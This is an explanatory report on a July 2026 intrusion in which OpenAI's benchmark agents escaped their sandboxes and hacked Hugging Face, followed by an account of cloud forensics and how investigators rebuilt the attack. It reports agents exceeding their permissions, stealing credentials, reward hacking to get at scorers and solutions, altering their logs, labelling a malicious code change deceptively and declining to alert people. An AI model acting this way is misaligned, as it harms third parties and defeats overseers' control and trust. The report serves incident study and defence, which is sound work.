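The agents could reach the internet through a shared package server, but doing so was awkward. On July 9, two agents independently gained full control of the virtual machines that contained their sandboxes. The second agent then tried to connect to the internet directly, but OpenAI's network controls blocked it, and it got through by exploiting the package server instead.

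The agents lacked a computer outside OpenAI, and that morning they found one in an environment that a customer had rented from the cloud company Modal. The customer was running an application for CyberGym, a hacking benchmark that shares many tasks with ExploitGym, and had left the application open to anyone on the internet. The agents took full control of the customer's environment, but not of Modal's platform. They could then use the environment to run programs, send requests to other services and pass results back to agents still inside OpenAI.

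In the summary that Schneier quotes, Hugging Face described this environment as an "external launchpad" for the whole campaign. The agents also used leaked credentials to get into an account on a storage service that OpenAI calls Organization 1, where they kept stolen credentials and attack files. By the time they began attacking Hugging Face in earnest, the agents were working through at least two outside parties unconnected to the evaluation.

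### From one dataset to administrative access

On July 10, an agent found working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and posted them for the other agents. OpenAI counted 14 credentials, while METR mentions two. The agents were relatively restrained for the rest of that day. Some tried to open accounts, and some asked the owners of private datasets for access. A few requests succeeded, while others got no answer.

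The intrusion into Hugging Face's own systems began early on Saturday, July 11:

- **July 11, 04:38.** An agent had uploaded a malicious dataset. A flaw in Hugging Face's dataset processing caused it to return internal information, including credentials for live systems. Less than half an hour later those credentials were on the message board.
- **July 11, 16:07.** Through a second flaw in dataset processing, an agent ran its own commands on a production worker, one of the programs that process datasets for the live site.
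- **That evening.** The agents set up command and control over several workers. One agent gained full control of the machine underneath a worker.
- **Around midnight.** An agent used a stolen credential to gain administrator-level access, for viewing only, to a cluster, a group of machines managed as one system.
- **Early July 12.** Agents started programs with extensive privileges in other connected clusters, which showed that they could change Hugging Face's systems as well as look at them.
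- **July 13, 00:50.** Agents downloaded private source code through Hugging Face's internal network, which they had joined with a stolen credential.

According to OpenAI, the agents went from running code on a single worker to having administrative access across several clusters in under 13 hours. They ran code on 41 production workers and took four private code repositories. They also collected credentials for cloud accounts, databases and Hugging Face's messaging system.

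About 700 agents took part. METR looked at 533 that were active on the message board at the time and found that over 90 percent joined the attack, most of them soon after the first flaw proved useful. Some directed others, giving them separate parts of the network to explore, but many had only a vague idea of how the attack would help. The agent that first ran commands on a Hugging Face worker was looking for records of earlier attempts at its task, and reasoned that even failed attempts might contain something new.

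At about 01:30 on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment. All eleven that METR's analysis ranked as the main coordinators of the attack had stopped by early that morning. METR does not know why, but suspects that an outside process shut them down, since the agents had not been discussing a shared deadline. The remaining agents could still do damage, and source code was stolen a day later. But by the time Hugging Face locked them out on July 13, the group was smaller and less coordinated than it had been on the evening of July 11. The last action that Hugging Face reconstructed took place at 14:14 on July 13.

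In notes on Hugging Face's timeline, Willison (2026) reports the company's view that a human attacker could have found and used the same flaws, but more slowly. On July 11, hundreds of agents could start work on a discovery within hours, while a human team would have had to choose which route to try first.

### What the agents did not harm

Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents altered any of the public models, datasets or applications it hosts. The company also checked the software it distributes and found it clean. That check mattered because one agent had changed a private source repository on July 13 and proposed adding the change to the main code. The proposal was closed before any of the change reached a release or the live site.

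Hugging Face found that the agents had opened only five customer datasets, and the names and files of all five suggested a connection to ExploitGym or CyberGym. The only customer records the agents read were technical details of searches on the dataset service. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data or products, and no evidence of harm to Organization 1 beyond the misuse of one user's account.

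The agents used public Hugging Face datasets to pass material around, which exposed some of what they had taken. In at least one case, an agent copied rows from a private dataset into a public one. The agents had credentials that would have allowed them to do much more damage, and the harm was limited mainly because they were looking for something specific.

### What the agents were looking for

Hugging Face believed that the whole intrusion was an attempt to cheat by stealing the test solutions, according to the summary that Schneier quotes. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the timeline, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI similarly treats the attack as reward hacking, in which a model earns a reward without doing the task as intended.

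METR and Redwood came to a different conclusion. They took 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, on the morning of July 11, and had an AI system classify the motives in their written reasoning, allowing several per agent. By its count, 97 agents cited access to the scoring system or information about it, and 89 cited solutions or records of other attempts. When the AI system had to choose one main motive for each agent, it chose the scoring system for about 60 percent and solutions or records for about 30 percent.

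METR's explanation is probably closer to the truth. Many agents were already convinced that their tasks had no solution, and they had the secret values. They thought they still needed a way to make those values look honestly earned, and for that they had to know how the scorer worked. Hugging Face could see what the agents opened but mostly not what they hoped to learn from it, and a dataset of past attempts would interest an agent with either motive.

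The percentages are less reliable than the general finding. The researchers did not have time to check the sorting closely, and they thought the two motives were often hard to tell apart. They also had to use GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, for their analysis. METR saw no sign that the model lied, but found that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about.

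Neither explanation involves a wish to hurt Hugging Face, but the agents did not think they had permission either. METR found many agents that described the attack as outside their task. One gave its reasons for continuing as "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Among roughly 1,300 records, METR found at most six agents that considered alerting a person, and none tried. The agents did observe some limits. When one suggested emailing a researcher to ask for access to a dataset, another vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system). The first agent complied, although both were using a computer that agents had broken into.

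### What each report left out

Hugging Face's investigators reconstructed a timeline of July 9 to July 13, partly from the agents' logs. It starts after the agents had reached the internet, so it does not include the warning signs inside OpenAI.

OpenAI's report covers the longest period and includes an episode that the other two reports omit. On July 19, agents broke out of a sandbox again, gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's own cloud systems and read 956 stored secrets. The resulting alert started the inquiry that led OpenAI to recognize its part in the Hugging Face attack. The report concentrates on technical lessons, and OpenAI left its review of how staff handled the early signals for later.

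OpenAI set June 26 to July 13 as the period for METR and Redwood's investigation, and nearly all the records the two organizations read were from July 7 or later. They agreed not to examine how the behavior arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The investigation also didn't cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the security breach, or the quality of OpenAI's own investigation.

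METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the text notes otherwise. It also acknowledges that it made some wording and editing decisions partly because it wanted companies to keep inviting outside investigators.

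Neither of the two August reports fully covers the decision of June 27. It was made during the period METR reviewed, but the terms of METR's review excluded the safeguards and OpenAI's response. OpenAI has described the decision but has not yet published its review of the process behind it.

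## Why short-lived sandboxes leave investigators little to work with

Investigators of the Hugging Face intrusion had unusually good evidence, including Hugging Face's logs and the agents' written reasoning. If the party behind an attack never comes forward, investigators may have only a few lines in the victim's log and the address of a sandbox that closed before anyone noticed the break-in.

Most of the obstacles are familiar from earlier cloud investigations. *NIST Cloud Computing Forensic Science Challenges* (Herman, Iorga and colleagues, 2020) describes 62 of them, from recovering deleted files to getting data from other countries. Four matter most for attacks by agents: evidence disappears along with the sandbox, many customers share one network address, many agents share one credential, and the surviving records belong to several companies in different countries.

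### The evidence and who holds it

An investigator would want five kinds of evidence about a sandbox. The host, the company that rents out the sandbox, has most of them, but it has some only while the sandbox is running.

| Evidence | Who holds it | What deletion does | What may survive elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disk | The host, on the customer's behalf | Removes the files or frees their space for reuse | Snapshots, and files the program saved to outside storage |
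| Memory | The host's machine, while the sandbox runs | Destroys it | Only a copy that someone made beforehand |
| Network records | The host's gateway, the victim and any service in between | Destroys copies inside the sandbox | The victim's log, and the host's connection records if it keeps them |
| Account records | The host, and any service that checked a credential | Usually nothing | Sign-ins, orders for sandboxes, and bills |
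| The model's transcript | Whoever runs the harness, and sometimes the model provider | Destroys any copy inside the sandbox | Copies on the harness operator's or the provider's computers |

According to Herman and colleagues, deleting a file in the cloud often removes only the pointers to its data, which stays on the disk until something overwrites it. Recovering the data depends on the host having suitable tools. Because customers share the storage, even a recovered file may be hard to tie to one of them. Investigators have a better chance with files that the program saved to a separate storage service.

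When a sandbox is deleted, the worst loss is usually its memory, which can hold the only copy of running programs, open connections and the keys to encrypted data. Logs stored only on the sandbox disappear too. Even if an investigator arrives before the deletion, copying the memory of a running machine changes it, and nobody can later check the copy against the original.

*CUSTOS* (Srinivasan and Paramadilok, 2026) points out that encryption between cloud services hides the content of messages from anyone recording the traffic. The times, endpoints and volume remain visible.

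The same paper used five public datasets to compare how much information different records give an investigator about each decision to allow or refuse access. Records organized around identities filled 64 to 75 percent of the fields the researchers wanted, while network records filled 18 to 30 percent. The comparison somewhat favors identity records, since many of the fields concern who requested access, and it doesn't show that anyone could reconstruct an attack from either type. Still, it is a reason to ask a host early for its account records, which usually remain after a sandbox is deleted.

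The transcript may have been stored inside or outside the sandbox, depending on where the harness ran. Some harnesses run inside the sandbox, so their copy of the transcript disappears when the sandbox is deleted, unless they have sent it elsewhere. Others run on a separate computer and use the sandbox only to carry out commands.

### Evidence that disappears with the sandbox

Srinivasan and Paramadilok measured how easily a container can be shut down before the evidence in it is saved. Containers are lightweight isolated environments that many companies use to run their own software. Security tools can shut down a suspicious container automatically, which stops the intruder but also destroys what was in memory. The paper calls this the "forensic shredder effect".

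The researchers planted a piece of evidence in a container's memory, then began copying the memory and killing the container at the same moment. They lost the evidence in all 1,000 trials. When they finished copying the memory before killing the container, they saved the evidence in all 1,000.

They also tested taking snapshots at regular intervals after an alert. In 200 trials, the snapshots always caught evidence that stayed in memory for a long time, but they missed evidence that appeared only briefly. Making the shutdown wait saved the brief evidence in all 200 trials. It delayed each shutdown by only 0.14 seconds and produced only about 10 megabytes of data per event. Saving brief evidence matters because much of what an agent does is brief. A command may run for a second or two before the harness sends the next one.

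The method requires the defender to control the shutdown and already have a reason for suspicion. Neither is true when an attacker's sandbox reaches its time limit at a host that has received no complaint. Modal's default limit is five minutes, so under that setting the victim would have to notice the attack, identify the host and persuade it to act within that time.

Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) estimates how delays affect an organization's investigation of its own cloud systems. If responders have arranged access in advance, they can copy a disk in 10 to 30 minutes and reach memory in seconds. Otherwise, copying the disk takes hours to days and getting the logs takes up to a day. The report lists memory as "Lost (100%)" in that case, because an attacker or an automatic process may restart or shut down the machine first. Without central logs, an organization may need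 days to months just to discover the incident. An outsider investigating somebody else's sandbox would probably do worse on all these measures.

Responders can destroy evidence too. Herman and colleagues warn that a host dealing with an incident may care more about restoring service than preserving evidence. Responders can manage this conflict if they think to preserve the evidence. OpenAI, for example, preserved the storage of its compromised package server when it took the server offline on July 5.

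### One address for 200 sandboxes

Hosts often put many sandboxes behind one public network address. A gateway forwards all their traffic under that address and gives each connection a port number so that replies reach the right sandbox. When the connection ends, the gateway can reuse that number for another connection.

In a hypothetical case, an online shop discovers that someone signed in to its administration page with a stolen password at 14:03. The shop's log shows one IP address, which belongs to a sandbox host. At that moment, 200 sandboxes run for 35 customers were using that address.

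The number of suspects depends partly on how precisely the investigator can time the attack. If the host runs 200 sandboxes at once behind the address and replaces each after five minutes, 40 new ones start every minute. The shop's clock and the host's might disagree by up to a minute in either direction, so the investigator has to consider a two-minute window, during which 280 sandboxes used the address. If the shop's log recorded only the hour, there would be 2,600 suspects.

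To single out one job, the host's records must contain:

- the public address and port of each connection, where it went, the internal address of the sandbox that made it, and exact start and end times;
- which sandbox had that internal address at the time, because the host reuses internal addresses as well;
- which job created the sandbox, when the sandbox started and stopped, and which account and credential placed the order;
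- how far the host's clocks were from standard time.

The shop has to supply the port and the exact time of the sign-in, but many web servers don't record a visitor's port by default. Without the port, the host can still search for sandboxes that connected to the shop during the two-minute window. If only one did, the investigator has found the right job. But if the shop is a popular site, nine sandboxes might have connected to it, and eight of them may have had nothing to do with the sign-in.

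If the host has kept its bills but discarded its connection records, the investigator can tell which sandboxes were running but not what they connected to, so all 280 remain under suspicion. The investigator could ask for information about every customer behind the address, but nearly all of them had nothing to do with the attack. One of the challenges Herman and colleagues list is that hosts and police have to separate one customer's evidence without exposing other customers' data.

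Even a perfect match identifies only a job and an account. The account's owner may be another victim, like the Modal customer whose environment OpenAI's agents took over.

### One credential for many agents

A credential is meant to identify a user, so it can help when an address doesn't, but not if many agents share it. In OpenAI's research environment, each run had its own container, but by design many runs shared one credential for the package server. Those runs would look like one user in a log that identified users only by their credentials.

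An investigator might still tell the agents apart by their containers' internal addresses or the timing of their requests. OpenAI also had the agents' transcripts, which an outsider would not have. On July 5 and 6, after discovering an intruder on the server, OpenAI removed the shared credential from new research workloads.

Agents can also inflate the count by creating accounts. On July 20, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had created. The number of accounts could therefore overstate or understate the number of agents.

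Stolen credentials also make investigation harder, because the victim's log shows a real user doing something that user is allowed to do. Srinivasan and Paramadilok give the example of CircleCI, which provides tools for building and testing software. An intruder there stole a session that had already passed multi-factor authentication. To work out what had happened, CircleCI drew on authentication, network and monitoring tools, system logs, and analyses by its partners. One stolen identity may also hide many agents, because they can share it, as OpenAI's agents did with the Hugging Face credentials they found.

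### Evidence divided among companies and countries

Herman and colleagues describe a criminal group that stores its data with one cloud company, rents computing power from a second and communicates through a third. None of the three has enough information to reconstruct the crime. Each may also depend on other companies. For example, an email service may keep its logs with another company that itself rents storage elsewhere, and an investigator has to trace the records through each one.

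In the Hugging Face case, the evidence was held by OpenAI, Hugging Face, a customer of Modal and a user of another storage service. The SANS Internet Storm Center noted that Hugging Face and OpenAI described the same intrusion "from opposite ends", five days apart. The two companies connected their investigations partly by comparing stolen credentials. Both were willing to talk, which made this about as favorable as such a case gets for investigators.

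An investigator who needs a legal order faces longer delays. Herman and colleagues write that a formal request to another country can significantly delay an investigation, and that it isn't always clear when investigators may collect data directly from a foreign service. A contract may not require the host to keep evidence or produce it by a deadline. Investigators in civil cases may also have limited power to obtain data.

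These delays add up because investigators often need one company's answer to know which company to ask next. Four requests that take two weeks each take eight weeks in total. If the last company keeps its logs for only 30 days, it will have deleted them before the request arrives. The records that investigators do receive may have different formats and inconsistent timestamps, which they have to reconcile before they can put events in order.

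*Agentic Cloud Decoys*, a July 2026 paper on using decoys to investigate intrusions, reviews earlier research and attributes the limits on customers' own investigations to scattered evidence, shared systems, hosts that reveal little about their infrastructure, and the lack of physical custody. Seizing a server is impractical because it would infringe the privacy of the other customers whose data is on it.

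### What survives anyway

The billing record remains after a sandbox is deleted. Herman and colleagues treat the metering of customers' use as one of the defining features of cloud computing. To charge for a five-minute sandbox, a host needs to know which account used it and for how long. Google Cloud's audit logs also record administrative actions automatically, so they can show who created or deleted a machine that no longer exists. A cloud keeps better records of some things than an ordinary computer does, including sign-ins to the cloud environment and the version history of files.

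Researchers are also finding ways to investigate attacks without the original environment. In serverless computing, the host runs code when a request comes in and may discard the environment soon afterwards. Srinivasan and Paramadilok discuss ERINYES, a system that sorts serverless activity by request and combines audit and network logs into a map of what each request led to. Investigators can use it after the event if somebody kept the logs.

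Agents also produce a great deal of evidence. Otto reports that Google found the tools used in its November case left "noisy forensic traces". These included Russian comments in the attackers' code, which is why Google describes the attackers as Russian-speaking. Google did not name a group or a state, so the traces did not settle who was responsible.

An attacker who makes many connections through shared addresses is easier to identify than one who makes a single connection. Suppose the online shop's log contains suspicious requests from three of the host's addresses, each at a known time. The host has 3,500 customers, and 35 of them are behind any one address at a time, so an unrelated customer has a 1 percent chance of being behind a particular address at the relevant time. If the host assigns addresses independently, the chance of being behind all three is one in a million. The expected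 number of innocent matches among the 3,500 customers falls from about 35 for one address to 0.0035 for three.

The host could do this without connection records if it knew which address each sandbox had used and when. The method is weaker for large customers, because a customer running thousands of sandboxes may have some using every address all day.

Noisy tools can still be hard to catch in the act. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Artex and other AI hacking tools are giving government defenders less time*, reports that Amazon executives think attackers can move quickly and blend in even when their tools leave recognizable traces. This is compatible with Google's finding, because a log can contain thousands of obvious signs of an attack that nobody reads until the next day. According to Google Cloud, the logs for a single server often reach millions of lines. When the signs are read that late, they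 are more useful for working out what happened than for stopping the attack.

### Which problems agents make worse

Most of these problems are older than AI agents. NIST's working group released a draft of its catalogue in 2014, and the catalogue includes machines that vanish, addresses that change and slow requests to other countries. The final version also mentions criminals who used a Google cloud service in 2009 to control a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

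Agents worsen the loss of evidence mainly by making disposable environments routine. A human intruder can also rent and delete machines, but has some reason to keep one that works. An agent's harness can create a new sandbox for every task, so evidence may disappear even when nobody is trying to hide anything.

AI agents have probably changed the problem of shared addresses least. To tell apart 200 agents that share an address, an investigator needs the same records as for 200 ordinary programs, although agents may make many more connections to sort through.

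The difference is larger for shared credentials. Ordinary programs that share a credential often do much the same thing, so it may not matter which one made a request. Agents with different tasks can use the same credential in very different ways, and an investigator who can't tell them apart may not be able to explain why any of them acted as it did.

Agents also help attacks outpace investigations. They can start using another company's service within minutes, while a legal request to that company takes as long as it did before. If the agents run on a rented model, investigators have one more company to ask, although the model provider's record of the agents' requests may justify the delay.

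## How investigators reconstructed thousands of automated actions

Hugging Face published an outline of the attack on July 16, 2026, three days after it shut the agents out, and a detailed timeline eleven days later. It could work this quickly because it had recovered a log the agents left behind and used AI to read it. METR and Redwood Research later used a similar approach on a much larger set of records from inside OpenAI.

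### From alerts to the agents' own log

Security software at a large company produces a constant stream of alerts, most of them harmless. Hugging Face uses a language model to sort them, a step known as triage, and a combination of several alerts exposed the intrusion. The July 16 disclosure presents this as a success for AI-assisted detection. The later timeline was more self-critical, according to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the technology company noze. Several layers of the defenses had raised alerts during the attack, but nobody prioritized them highly enough or connected them in time.

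The two accounts are compatible if the connection came late, as the dates suggest. The agents first extracted credentials from Hugging Face's systems early on a Saturday, and the company cut them off on the Monday. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. Elastic, which sells security software, reports that its existing detection rules watch for this kind of behavior. Elastic has an interest in saying so, but its claim fits Hugging Face's own account, in which the alerts existed and the response was slow.

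While shutting the agents out, Hugging Face's responders retrieved some of the agents' logs from the outside sandbox they had used to launch the attack. The agents used many short-lived sandboxes, but they relied on this one throughout the campaign, so it still held records when the responders reached it.

The recovered log included work that Hugging Face's own systems could not have recorded, such as the agents' preparations on other companies' machines. About 28 percent of the logged actions date from July 9 and 10, before the agents had broken into Hugging Face's internal systems. But the log was incomplete. Agents that worked from inside OpenAI, or through other services, may not appear in it, so the figure of roughly 17,600 actions is a minimum for the whole group.

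### Grouping the actions and finding out which ones worked

Hugging Face ran its own AI agents over the log to build a timeline, extract indicators of compromise and list the credentials that the intruders had touched. The intruding agents had encrypted some of the material. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that Hugging Face eventually recovered. The rest were also in the logs, but investigators had to reconstruct the key to read them.

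The investigators also grouped the actions into about 6,280 clusters, averaging 2.8 actions each. Grouping helps because one small job often takes several actions. An agent might try to open a file, get an error, correct the file path and try again. An analyst who spent one minute on each action would need about 294 hours, or 37 eight-hour days, to review the log. At one minute per cluster, the review would still take 13 days.

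A company that has been breached needs to know within hours which credentials to revoke. Hugging Face reported that AI did in hours an analysis that would usually take days. It did not have a human team repeat the work for comparison, but the claim is believable given that there were thousands of actions to reconstruct.

The agents' log shows what they tried to do, and Hugging Face's own logs help to show what happened. The investigators therefore compared the two. Suppose the agents' log contains a command, sent at 18:02, to copy a private file. Hugging Face's logs for that minute might contain:

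- a matching download, in which case the agents probably got the file;
- a refused request, in which case the attempt failed;
- no matching entry, in which case the command may never have arrived, or Hugging Face's logs may have a gap.

An investigator who assumed that every command in the agents' log had worked could greatly overestimate the damage. Hugging Face also had to separate real effects from what it called "decoy activity", but its disclosure does not explain what the decoys were.

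Other records helped establish what the agents had taken or changed. Noze reports that Hugging Face used records of network traffic to rule out bulk copying from an internal database. Hugging Face also found that the file hashes of its published software matched the expected values. Such checks are especially valuable because they do not depend on anything the agents wrote.

Some details remain unsettled, including when the agents used a stolen credential. According to noze's summary of the timeline, the credential gave them administrator access to several clusters at 22:43 on July 11. OpenAI says an agent obtained it shortly before midnight and used it around midnight. The two companies may be dating different steps, or one may have the time wrong. The difference of about an hour has little effect on the overall story, but it would matter to someone trying to work out which of several hundred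 agents used the credential first.

### What "machine speed" means

Hugging Face wrote that AI-driven attack tools operate "at machine speed". The recovered actions span 107.8 hours, from 02:28 UTC on July 9 to 14:14 on July 13. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, an animated replay of the attack, gives the exact total as 17,613 actions, or one every 22 seconds on average.

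The daily counts in noze's summary add up to exactly the same total, and the replay also shows a peak on the third day.

| Date | Recovered actions | Hours covered | Actions per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 9 | 3,779 | 21.5 | 175 |
| July 10 | 1,135 | 24 | 47 |
| July 11 | 7,677 | 24 | 320 |
| July 12 | 3,892 | 24 | 162 |
| July 13 | 1,130 | 14.2 | 79 |
| Whole period | 17,613 | 107.8 | 163 |

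Even on July 11, their busiest day, the agents averaged only one action every 11 seconds. A person who knew what to type could keep that up for a few minutes. A skilled attacker who entered a command every 30 seconds for eight hours would enter 960 a day, so eight such people could match the agents' total for July 11. By contrast, Anthropic saw several requests per second at the peak of the 2025 espionage campaign.

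The average is a poor measure of how fast any one agent worked, because it combines hundreds of agents and smooths out bursts and pauses. Actions also differ in size, since one command can start a program that makes thousands of requests by itself.

"Machine speed" better describes how little time the agents lost. They worked through a weekend without breaks, and when one made a discovery, it could immediately pass it to hundreds of others. This helps explain how they spread across several clusters in under 13 hours.

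A high number of actions is also a poor measure of progress, because a more careful intruder could have done the same damage in far fewer steps. Mexico Business News' *OpenAI AI Breached Four More Online Services* describes an assessment that found the agents repeated redundant actions, produced large volumes of incoherent commands and returned to tasks they had already finished.

The rate also depends on the period used. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that Hugging Face corrected its wording about how long the attack lasted. The recovered campaign took about four and a half days, but the agents were inside Hugging Face's infrastructure for only about two and a half. Dividing all 17,613 actions by the shorter period would give 294 an hour, which is far too high because more than a quarter of the actions came before that period began.

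### Why hosted models refused to help

Hugging Face first tried to analyze the log with leading commercial models, which run on their providers' servers. This required sending large quantities of real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests. Noze identifies the models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, and reports that their filters treated analyzing an exploit the same way as launching one.

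An attacker who wants to improve a piece of malicious code and an investigator who wants to understand it may send a model exactly the same text. A filter that checks only the text cannot reliably distinguish the two requests, because the difference lies in who is asking and why. Providers could allow such requests from everyone, but that would also help attackers.

Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, and ran it on its own computers, where no outside provider could block the work. This also kept the stolen credentials in the log inside the company, which would have been a good reason to use a local model even if the commercial ones had worked. Hugging Face said its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. It advised other companies to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it.

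When METR and Redwood investigated the attack at OpenAI's offices, OpenAI's filters initially interfered with their analysis too. OpenAI then gave them access to GPT-5.6 Sol without the filters, which METR called "crucial for our work". So a provider can quickly make an exception for investigators it knows, and OpenAI had invited METR and Redwood. But a company that has just discovered a break-in may have no contact at the provider who can approve an exception that day.

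One solution is for providers to approve defenders in advance. Anthropic had started doing this before the July intrusion through Project Glasswing, which gave trusted defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model the public could not use. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. But reading an intruder's commands after an attack is different work from finding flaws beforehand. An investigator needs access at short notice to a model that will accept real malicious code.

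Anyone, including attackers, can use open-weight models without approval. Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, tested GLM-5.3, the successor to the model Hugging Face used. In simulated attacks, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time but failed against Claude models with safeguards in place. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, the developer of GLM-5.3, so the comparison is not neutral, but the paper acknowledges that GLM-5.3 can also help defenders. Strict safeguards had stopped Hugging Face from using Claude in July.

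### How METR and Redwood read 1,300 transcripts

Hugging Face had a log of commands, while METR and Redwood had the agents' transcripts and their messages to one another. The transcripts include the agents' written reasoning as well as their actions. This evidence was much richer, and there was far more of it. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

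OpenAI's copy of the message board's storage area contained about 20 million files and folders. About 1.2 million of these had names beginning with a marker that the agents used for messages. Most were fragments of larger files, which agents had cut into hundreds or thousands of pieces to post. After reassembling the fragments, the investigators had about 6,000 files and 63,000 other messages, plus a few thousand items they could not classify with confidence.

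The investigators also needed to know whether they were missing relevant transcripts. OpenAI first gave them about 285, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. To test this set, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board and tried to match each one to an agent in the set. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and they could match only three of those. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and concluded that the set contained roughly 30 percent of the activity related to the attack.

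OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which were already in the first set. It found these with a simpler search for any agent that had used the main message board during the week of the attack. This time the investigators traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that produced them, and most of the others to an agent in the set. METR concluded that it had a little over 90 percent of the activity on the board.

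A search for known signs of an attack tends to find the parts that investigators already know about. The first set came from such a search, which had seemed a reasonable way to choose it. The random sample revealed the gap because the investigators drew it from a separate record, the message board.

#### Working out when things happened

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each agent but no times for individual actions. The investigators estimated the missing times from moments when an agent happened to see the time, for instance in a reply from a website. If an agent saw 10:00 at step 100 and 10:10 at step 140, they would place step 120 at 10:05.

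The investigators tested this method by hiding known times and estimating them from the known times on either side. Across about 139,000 tests, half the estimates were within about 12 seconds, and 99.8 percent were within five minutes. The worst was about nine hours off. These results somewhat overstate the method's accuracy, because known times tend to be close together, and estimates are least reliable where known times are far apart. OpenAI also looked up the exact times of 20 actions, and the investigators' estimates for these were accurate to within a few minutes.

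#### Letting AI do most of the reading

The investigators could not read this much text in six days, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol search all the transcripts for twelve kinds of behavior, including attacks on Hugging Face, attempts to deceive people and attempts to alter records. The model explained what was happening in each passage it found and rated the passage's importance from one to five. Other AI agents then read the highest-rated passages along with a random selection and wrote reports for the human investigators to check.

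The $400,000 worth of free model access comes to roughly $300 per transcript. OpenAI also raised the investigators' usage limit tenfold, to 400 million tokens a minute. Few victims of an attack could expect similar help. Hugging Face's investigation was probably much cheaper because there was far less text to analyze, but the company still needed computers powerful enough to run a large model.

### Mistakes by the AI analysts

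METR warned that its AI analysts had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One left out a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another made up differences between two sets of transcripts. Some behavior was also hard to spot. The first search for deception missed the false entries in the transcripts, which the investigators found only on their third visit to OpenAI.

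In another case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with a label that made it look like routine diagnostics. The AI analyst that wrote up the episode did not make clear that the change was malicious and the label deceptive. A second AI analyst reviewed the case and suggested that the first might have made the behavior sound too worrying, because other agents had approved the change.

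METR's human investigators could not check all of the AI analysts' output, which ran to well over a thousand pages and was often hard to follow. They had no time to read much of the output from at least three of the twelve searches. METR thought that human researchers with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that a similar investigation without AI would have been completely infeasible in the time available.

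This unreliability matters less when a person can easily check the AI analyst's claims. If the analyst reports that an agent used a particular credential, a person can look for it in Hugging Face's logs. Checking a claim that the agent attacked Hugging Face to learn about the scoring system requires reading a long transcript, and the reader may still disagree with the analyst. Hugging Face mostly asked questions whose answers were easy to check, so its AI analysis is probably more dependable than METR's findings about motives. However, the disclosure gives no error rate for that analysis, and mistakes are most likely to go unnoticed where Hugging Face had no log of its own to compare.

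### Copies that the agents could not reach

Agents altered some of their own records in the July incident, so investigators must check an agent's log against copies the agent could not reach. METR had some protection because its transcripts came from a different recording system and did not change when agents edited the logs inside their sandboxes.

A transcript stored outside a sandbox can still be false, because it records whatever the sandbox sent. METR found only small, obvious false entries but acknowledged that it could have missed subtler ones. To check a transcript, an investigator needs a record made by another machine, such as the server that received a command or the network equipment that carried it.

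A copy is also less reliable if agents could have altered the original first. OpenAI copied the message board on July 20, but the day before, agents had gained enough access to its systems to make changing the board fairly easy. METR saw agents try and fail to edit or delete messages, and thought it unlikely that they had altered the board in any important way. But it had no transcripts from July 19 and could not rule this out. Agents could also have altered a victim's logs. They had administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure, so the company's most trustworthy logs are those it kept outside those systems.

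Some of the best independent copies belonged to people who had no part in the incident. HiddenLayer (2026), a company that protects AI systems, runs software that monitors public sites for threats. During the attack, this software automatically catalogued two public repositories that the agents were using and their change histories, so the catalogue would still contain anything the agents deleted later.

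Employees of the startup Parse found a much larger collection by accident. In September, they learned that OpenAI's agents had tried to use Parse's product in June, and while investigating, they found pieces of the agents' code on a public web service. According to Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, they and several other researchers spent two weeks decoding the material and reassembled more than 80,000 payloads, the scripts and data that the agents had tried to run or send.

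These payloads can't be added to Hugging Face's count of 17,613 actions, because many may never have run and Hugging Face told the researchers that it already had copies of them. They are more useful as a check on the original investigation. Hugging Face confirmed that they matched what its responders had found, although it hadn't known about this particular collection. The agents had tried to delete traces of their work, but this material had been publicly available for more than two months.

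## Identifying the machine, the model and the people behind an attack

By July 16, 2026, Hugging Face could list much of what the intruding agents had done, but it did not know whose agents they were. It found out four days later, when OpenAI contacted it about stolen credentials. Investigators of deliberate attacks rarely get that kind of help. Anthropic blamed the 2025 espionage campaign on a Chinese state-sponsored group but published little of its evidence, and Google described the people behind exploit_agent only as Russian-speaking.

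### How investigators reach a judgment

People often treat attribution as a puzzle that investigators either solve or don't. Rid and Buchanan (2014), in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, describe it as a judgment that can be more or less certain. They divide the work into three layers:

- Technical: how the intruder got in, and what traces the intruder's software and network connections left.
- Operational: what kind of attacker would have the skills, preparation and interest for such an attack. Analysts combine the technical findings with other information and compare rival explanations.
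- Strategic: who is responsible, why they did it and how to respond.

Investigators tend to be less certain at each successive layer. A log may show exactly how an intruder got in, but investigators have to infer the motive, and they usually need evidence from outside the computer to do so.

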